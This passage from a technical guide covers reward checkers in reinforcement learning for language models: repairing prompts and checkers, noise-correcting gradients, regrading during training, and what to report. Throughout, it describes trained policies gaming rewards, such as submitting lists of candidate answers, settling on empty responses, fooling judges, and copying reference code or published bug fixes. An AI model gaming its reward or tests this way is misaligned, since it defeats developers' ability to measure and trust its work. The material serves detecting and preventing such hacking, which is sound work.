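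The 60 rejections no longer support an upper limit of 5%, because the developer had already seen those distractors when writing the repair. The developer should write new ones, such as lists of candidate answers on separate lines or in separate boxes. If the checker rejects these and still accepts the paraphrases, the prompt can stay. The developer should also rerun the tests on the other prompts that use the checker, since some may have correct answers with more than one number.

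### Dropping, repairing or rewriting

*Dropping* a prompt is quick and can't introduce a new error, but it can discard a lot of data. It makes sense when the fault affects only one prompt, or when nobody can determine the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with 12,275 programming problems and kept 2,723 after cleaning. Among other things, they removed problems with few correct solutions or with tests that accepted too many wrong ones. They acknowledge that they gave up some usable problems to get cleaner labels. When a new test fails a program previously labelled correct, the test, the label or the problem may be at fault, and investigating each case takes time.

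*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) dropped tasks for a different reason. Its checker, Dafny, proves that a program meets a written specification, but the specification may be too weak or may give away the solution. After a language model rated the specifications, a filter kept 196 of 677 tasks from one source and 294 of 443 from another. Training reward was much lower on the filtered tasks, as expected after removing easy rewards, but this doesn't show whether the trained model was better.

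Repairing the checker avoids discarding data, and one repair can improve grading on thousands of prompts. Repairing unit tests is slower because each task has its own suite, but Rajan's automated repair loop cost about 40 cents per repaired task. Rajan doesn't claim that training on the repaired tasks produces a better model.

*CodeContests+* offers some evidence that better tests improve training. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the rebuilt tests outscored one trained with the original tests on new programming problems, by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The main risk of repairing a checker is that it may start rejecting correct answers it used to accept.

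*Rewriting* the prompt is better when the checker follows its contract but the prompt asks for something else. If the policy answers "21 cubic metres", adding "give a whole number of litres" to the prompt is safer than teaching the checker to convert units. If a coding test needs a particular function name, the prompt can state it. Rewriting can also fix a guessable prompt, for instance by asking how much water remains instead of whether more than 20,000 litres remain. But the rewritten prompt is a new task, so the developer has to check the reference answer and measure the policy pass rate again.

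### Correcting the gradient

A developer can also leave the prompt and checker alone and adjust the training update to allow for the checker's errors. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − false-positive rate) / J

where J is 1 minus both error rates. Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights an accepted response by that rate, and a rejected one by that rate minus 1. The table shows both corrections for the earlier example checker, which accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones.

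| Method | Value if accepted | Value if rejected | Average for a correct response | Average for a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction recovers the true reward on average, but it divides by J, so a small J magnifies random variation. With a J of 0.1, every difference in reward becomes ten times as large. The forward correction does not divide by J.

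Neither correction has any effect under the usual GRPO formula. Within a group, each method assigns one value to accepted responses and another to rejected ones, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns all three rows into the same advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

The forward correction and the uncorrected reward both have a gap of 0.7 between correct and wrong responses. They differ only by a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that in the idealised theory adding a constant doesn't change the average gradient. Any benefit must come from practical details, such as small groups and limits on the size of each update. The forward correction also skips the normalisation, so silent groups can affect training. Some of its gain may come from that rather than from accounting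 better for errors.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the developer sends a random share of the rejected responses to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and the developer sends 60 of the 600 rejected ones to the model. If the model labels four of them correct, then an estimated 40 of the 600 are false negatives. The false-negative rate is then 40 out of 440, or about 9%. This assumes that the 400 accepted responses are all correct and that the small model's labels are reliable.

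In experiments with a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points for four models. With eight attempts per problem, two of the models scored slightly lower with the correction than with the uncorrected checker. The gain was much larger with planted errors that depended on the format of the answer. One model averaged 31.9% with the forward correction and 17.6% without a correction, which was below its score before training.

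The method therefore suits frequent errors that the policy can't exploit, especially when the developer can estimate their rate but can't easily remove them. It doesn't suit wrong reference answers that match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on these even when it used the true error rate. They also report that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

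Both corrections will probably run into trouble in that case because they treat all accepted responses alike. On the tank prompt, the backward correction would give 1.29 to both a correct solution and a list of candidate answers, so the developer would still have to repair the checker.

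## Repeating the tests during training, and what they miss

A checker can pass every test in a fixed set before training and still fail later, because training changes the policy's answers. The distractors for the tank problem cover the mistakes that the developer thought of and those that the starting model made. After a few hundred updates, the policy may be writing wrong answers of a kind that isn't in the set.

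*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robot control, explains why such gaps do more harm during training. When a checker is used only to rank responses, the models that wrote them had no access to the scores, and the checker's errors tend to average out. But training searches for responses that score well, so one rare kind of wrong response that scores highly can make the checker useless.

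### Evidence that errors drift

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a judge's errors depend on the model it grades. Fifteen language models solved the same problems, and each judged solutions from all fifteen without seeing a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to carry an early mistake consistently to the end, and the judge accepted the result.

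This experiment compared two models instead of following one policy through training, and it involved no reinforcement learning. The explanation also doesn't apply to a rule-based checker, which ignores the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi therefore call drift a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer.

Rewards without a trusted reference can become less accurate during training. In one run, the most common answer among the model's own attempts served as the reference, and reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge graded medical answers against lists of criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

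When a reference exists, the evidence on whether a checker's error rate drifts during training is mixed. Error rates rose sharply in the experiments with planted faults, and Huang and colleagues' policy learned to fool a judge that had reference answers, so drift is clearly possible. But the leaky Python tests that Zhang studied wrongly rewarded about the same share of programs at the end of training as at the start. How often ordinary checkers drift is unknown.

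### How to retest

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest models, describes an agent that attacked the training environments while the developers fixed the faults it found, until it could no longer find a working exploit. The developers still audited responses regularly during training, in case the policy found an exploit the agent had missed. A grader also removed the reward from responses it confirmed as hacks, and these stayed below 2% of the total. That figure excludes any hacks the grader failed to recognise.

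A retest has five steps:

1. At regular intervals, draw a random sample of recently rewarded responses.
2. Grade them again, by hand or with a stricter checker that plays no part in the reward.
3. Estimate how much of the training reward went to correct responses, and plot this next to the training reward.
4. Work out why the checker accepted each wrong response, and add the response and some variations on it to the distractors.
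5. Repair the checker and rerun the paraphrase and distractor tests on all prompts.

Suppose a developer regrades 50 rewarded responses every 25 steps (invented numbers):

| Step | Training reward | Wrong responses among the 50 | Reward earned by correct responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 75 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

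The training reward climbs throughout, but by step 75 the model solves fewer problems than it did at step 25. A rise from one wrong response to two could easily be chance, but a rise to nine is a good reason to stop and read them. The developer should also regrade some rejected responses, since this estimate leaves out correct answers that received no reward.

The gap can understate how common a trick has become, because a response may contain both the trick and a correct solution. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems in an environment with a known loophole. In the runs where hacking persisted under random audits, 36% to 52% of responses late in training earned the reward with a wrong program, but 84% to 95% contained the trick. Once the developer can recognize a trick, plotting its frequency is also useful.

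*MiMo-V2.6* describes a useful procedure for regrading, which Xiaomi applied to its coding tasks. An auditing agent first sets out what a correct solution requires, then judges four attempts against those requirements and compares its verdicts with the rewards. If a verdict and a reward disagree in either direction, the task goes to review.

The second grader can also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against one set of judges that learned to write responses that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their true quality. A person should therefore read at least part of every sample.

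### Choosing which responses to regrade

A random sample is right for the plot, but starting with the groups that have the fewest accepted responses finds new faults faster. Li and colleagues compared this method with choosing whole groups at random, regrading a third of the accepted responses with each method. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the checks caught a hack when the low-scoring groups came first, compared with 44% to 46% with random groups. GRPO also gives a false positive its largest advantage in the low-scoring groups.

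In both arms, hacks caught by the stricter checker received a lower reward than ordinary failures. Hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps when the checks started with the low-scoring groups, but it kept rising when the groups were chosen at random. The experiments covered two environments and models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. They began when about a quarter of responses were already hacks, and they assumed that the stricter checker was reliable. A developer who copies the method still needs a separate random sample for the plot, because false positives are more common in the low-scoring groups than overall.

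One false positive usually means there are others like it. When Ray slightly altered the responses that had fooled a deliberately buggy checker, every case in the next round fooled it too. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write fast code for graphics processors, adds hacks to a database as they appear. A second model that inspects suspicious code is given the three most similar past cases.

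Even a growing collection of test inputs covers only the weaknesses someone has already found. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42 after a judge was retrained on inputs that had fooled it. Another search then found new inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### How often to retest

There is no established interval for repeating the tests, but several experiments show how quickly a policy can exploit a fault. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, the checker with a loose tolerance was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against a judge that answered only yes or no. Five collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which the policies settled on within about 170 steps.

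Policies take longer to exploit other faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with eight biases planted in language model judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Early retests should therefore be well under 50 steps apart, and testing should not stop because of a clean result at step 200.

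If a retest finds an exploit, the developer should pause the run until the checker is fixed. In Egashira and colleagues' "python" run, using a trusted checker on one step in ten only slowed the collapse a little, which suggests that occasional correct grading can't make up for an exploit that all the other steps reward. The result doesn't show how often to retest, because the trusted checker was used to change the reward rather than to inspect responses.

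The amount of regrading also matters if the results feed back into the reward. In Li and colleagues' programming runs, checking a fifth of the accepted responses suppressed hacking, but checking a tenth did not. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the trained policy also hacked less when the audits covered more of its initial hacks.

### Warning signs between retests

Some changes in the training record justify an early retest, though each can have an innocent cause.

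If reward rises while held-out accuracy stalls, the policy may be exploiting the checker. It may also have memorised the training problems or learned the required format, or the held-out problems may be harder. If regrading shows that nearly all the rewarded responses are correct, the checker isn't the cause. Held-out accuracy is also an unreliable sign of hacking. In Li and colleagues' programming experiments, it barely moved even when hacking was widespread.

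*Responses suddenly look alike.* The policy may have found a phrase or layout that triggers a false positive, or it may have settled on the requested format or one good method. To find out, the developer can add the shared feature to a wrong answer and run the checker on it. Some developers track entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are, but Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it as a sign of healthy training. Varied responses don't show that training is healthy either, because the checker can reward many different errors, as it did in Zhang's experiment.

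*The policy starts to pass prompts that it used to fail.* *Kevin* (2025), another project on code for graphics processors, reports that hacking typically appears when tasks are too hard for the model. In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to improve on.

A jump in reward can also mean that the policy has learned a skill that many hard prompts share, or that a repaired checker has begun to accept correct answers. Real skill should carry over to a restated task of the same difficulty. In *CUDA-L1*, a sharp rise in reward prompts an inspection by the second model. The training code also reduces any such rise, which limits the damage from a hack but may slow learning from a real improvement.

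Software can do some of this monitoring. Gupta and Joshi's study of planted judge biases includes an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. They report that it flagged all six hacked runs. The agent doesn't propose repairs, and the analysis relies mainly on one 4-billion-parameter model.

### What answer-level tests cannot cover

Retesting can miss a wrong reference answer, just as the original tests can, if the second grader uses the same reference. If both graders use 12,600 for the tank problem, they will agree on every response and the gap will stay at zero. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and in 62% of a sample of problems that require database queries. To catch these errors, the developer needs someone to solve the problem without seeing the stored answer. Prompts on which several strong models agree on an answer that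 the checker rejects are good ones to check first.

Answer-level tests also miss correct answers that the policy reached in the wrong way. *MiMo-V2.6* describes software-repair tasks in which agents had to fix a bug in an old version of a project. Some downloaded a newer version and copied the published fix. A copied fix can be correct, so a stricter test of the program wouldn't reject it. Xiaomi's developers instead restricted network access and removed later versions of the code.

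Grading the reasoning as well introduces another checker with its own errors. Gupta and Joshi report on a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Rewording the policy's responses eliminated 43% of its gain in reward.

Answer-level tests also cannot show whether a policy can alter the environment that grades it. The developer has to prevent that by isolating the grader and restricting access.

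### What to report about a checker

Gupta and Joshi found results hard to compare because papers rarely describe their checkers in enough detail to reproduce the errors. They propose a list of items to report. The table gives those that concern the checker, with a reason for each.

| Item to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| name, version and answer-extraction settings | two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on about half of Xin's rewrites |
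| coverage and the share of invalid responses | a crash or an unfinished response differs from a wrong answer |
| how much a judge grades at a time, and the limit on output length | both can change its verdicts |
| the grader used for the final evaluation, listed separately | it may differ from the training checker and make different errors |
| false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training | the rates may change as the policy does |
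| whether errors are random or systematic, with false positives and false negatives tested separately | checkers with the same J can have very different effects |
| results of deliberate attacks, if a language model judges | ordinary responses may not expose its weaknesses |
| true reward alongside training reward | a rising training reward can hide falling accuracy |

They also recommend auditing the reference answers and publishing the checker's verdicts and code. Their recommendations for the experiment as a whole include repeating runs with different random seeds, testing more than one family of models, and comparing the results with training on random rewards.

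Error rates from the start and end of training won't show when a problem began, and they can miss a trick that the policy used for a while and then dropped. A developer who retests regularly can publish the error rates from every test instead. The list also omits the contract, which readers need to tell whether rejecting "21 cubic metres" was an error or the intended result.
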